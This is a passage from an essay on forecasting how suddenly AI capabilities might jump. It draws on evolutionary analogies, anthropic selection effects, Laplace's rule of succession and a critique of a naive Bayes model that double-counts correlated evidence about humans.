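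The same issue affects attempts to use evolution as an upper limit on the computation needed to produce general intelligence. Cotra put the total computation done by evolving nervous systems, from the earliest animals to humans, at about 10^41 operations. That figure may be too low to serve as an upper limit, because if Earth was unusually lucky, a typical repetition of evolution would need far more.

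Selection effects have much less bearing on whether intelligence arrives suddenly. A species that developed science in small steps over 200 million years could also ask how it got there. The exception is a leap that required extraordinary luck. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps*, an online discussion of what might have helped other animals build up culture, imagines a single mutation that changed fifty things at once, all of them necessary. Selection effects could explain why humans see such an unlikely event in their own past, though the commenter doesn't seem to believe it happened. If it did, the change was not simple, and AI developers would have less reason to expect to stumble on something similar.

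Abilities that evolved more than once are safer evidence, because only one of those lineages had to succeed for observers to exist. Ravens and parrots solve difficult problems, although their ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, so complex learning probably didn't depend on a fluke. Human-scale technology has appeared only once and may have depended on a fluke.

Selection also affects attempts to count how often a larger brain leads to a leap. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a chance from a few trials, is

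(successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

Humans were bound to be among the successes, so it makes sense to calculate the chance without them too.

| Large increases in brain size that one counts | Chance of a leap per increase, with humans | Without humans |
|---|---|---|
| 2, macaque to chimpanzee and chimpanzee to human | 50% | 33% |
| 20, across many animals (an invented number) | 9% | 5% |

Even the lowest figure adds up over repeated attempts. AI developers triple their computation about nine times in six years. If each tripling is comparable to one of these increases, the same approach puts the chance of at least one leap in six years at 9 ÷ (19 + 9 + 1), or 31 percent. Counting the past six years as nine attempts without such a leap lowers the chance over the next six to 9 ÷ (28 + 9 + 1), or 24 percent.

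### Other leaps in evolution

Another way to get beyond a single case is to look at evolutionary transitions that had nothing to do with human intelligence. Single-celled organisms evolved into multicellular ones more than twenty separate times. Most of these lines stayed small and simple, but a few, including animals and land plants, developed large, complex bodies.

The Cambrian explosion looks more like a sudden change. Most major groups of animals first appear in the fossil record within about 20 million years, starting roughly 540 million years ago. That is around half a percent of the history of life, but nearly three times as long as the time since humans and chimpanzees separated. Some of these groups may be older than their earliest fossils, since animals without hard parts rarely fossilize.

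Whether a change looks sudden depends on the measure as well as the timescale. The efficiency of electric lighting as a whole rose fairly smoothly, while the efficiency of LEDs stayed low for decades after 1960 and then rose sharply in the 1990s. Similarly, the growth of brain size in human ancestors looks gradual on a graph, while the growth of human technology looks like a leap.

Invasive species can have a sudden impact without improving. A settler released European rabbits in Australia in 1859, and within a century there were hundreds of millions of them. The rabbits had hardly changed, but Australia had plenty of food and few effective predators. However, people remember the rabbits because they spread so far, and most introduced species never become pests.

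These cases make it less surprising that evolution could produce a leap even if intelligence improves smoothly, because sudden changes in impact also happen for other reasons. In the worked example, that means a higher *q* and a smaller update towards hard takeoff. The cases could also suggest that thresholds are common in complex systems, including AI, but a forecaster would need a specific reason to expect one in AI development.

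### Counting humans three times

Forecasters can also combine several analogies in one model. In 2021, a group working on AI risk did this with evidence from human evolution, the human brain, human culture and history, machine learning, and the longer history of AI. They used this evidence to estimate how hard it is to make a mind near the human level slightly more intelligent, and how quickly further improvements get harder. They also considered whether intelligence has a limit not far above the human level, and whether progress depends mainly on intelligence or on something slower, such as physical experiments.

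The part of the model on human evolution covers two questions from Yudkowsky's 2013 argument: whether intelligence rose faster as our ancestors approached the human level, and whether selection for intelligence had become much stronger.

This approach usefully separates whether a claim about biology is true from whether it matters for AI. An expert may be confident that intelligence rose quickly among human ancestors and still have no idea what that implies for a neural network.

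Its weakness is that it combines the evidence with a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the pieces as independent once one knows how hard improvements are. Human evolution, the human brain and human culture are not independent, because all three describe the same species. If each one seems to double the odds of hard takeoff, a forecaster who starts at 30 percent and treats them as separate evidence will multiply the odds by eight and arrive at 77 percent. If they are three descriptions of one leap, the odds should only double, which raises the forecast to 46 percent.
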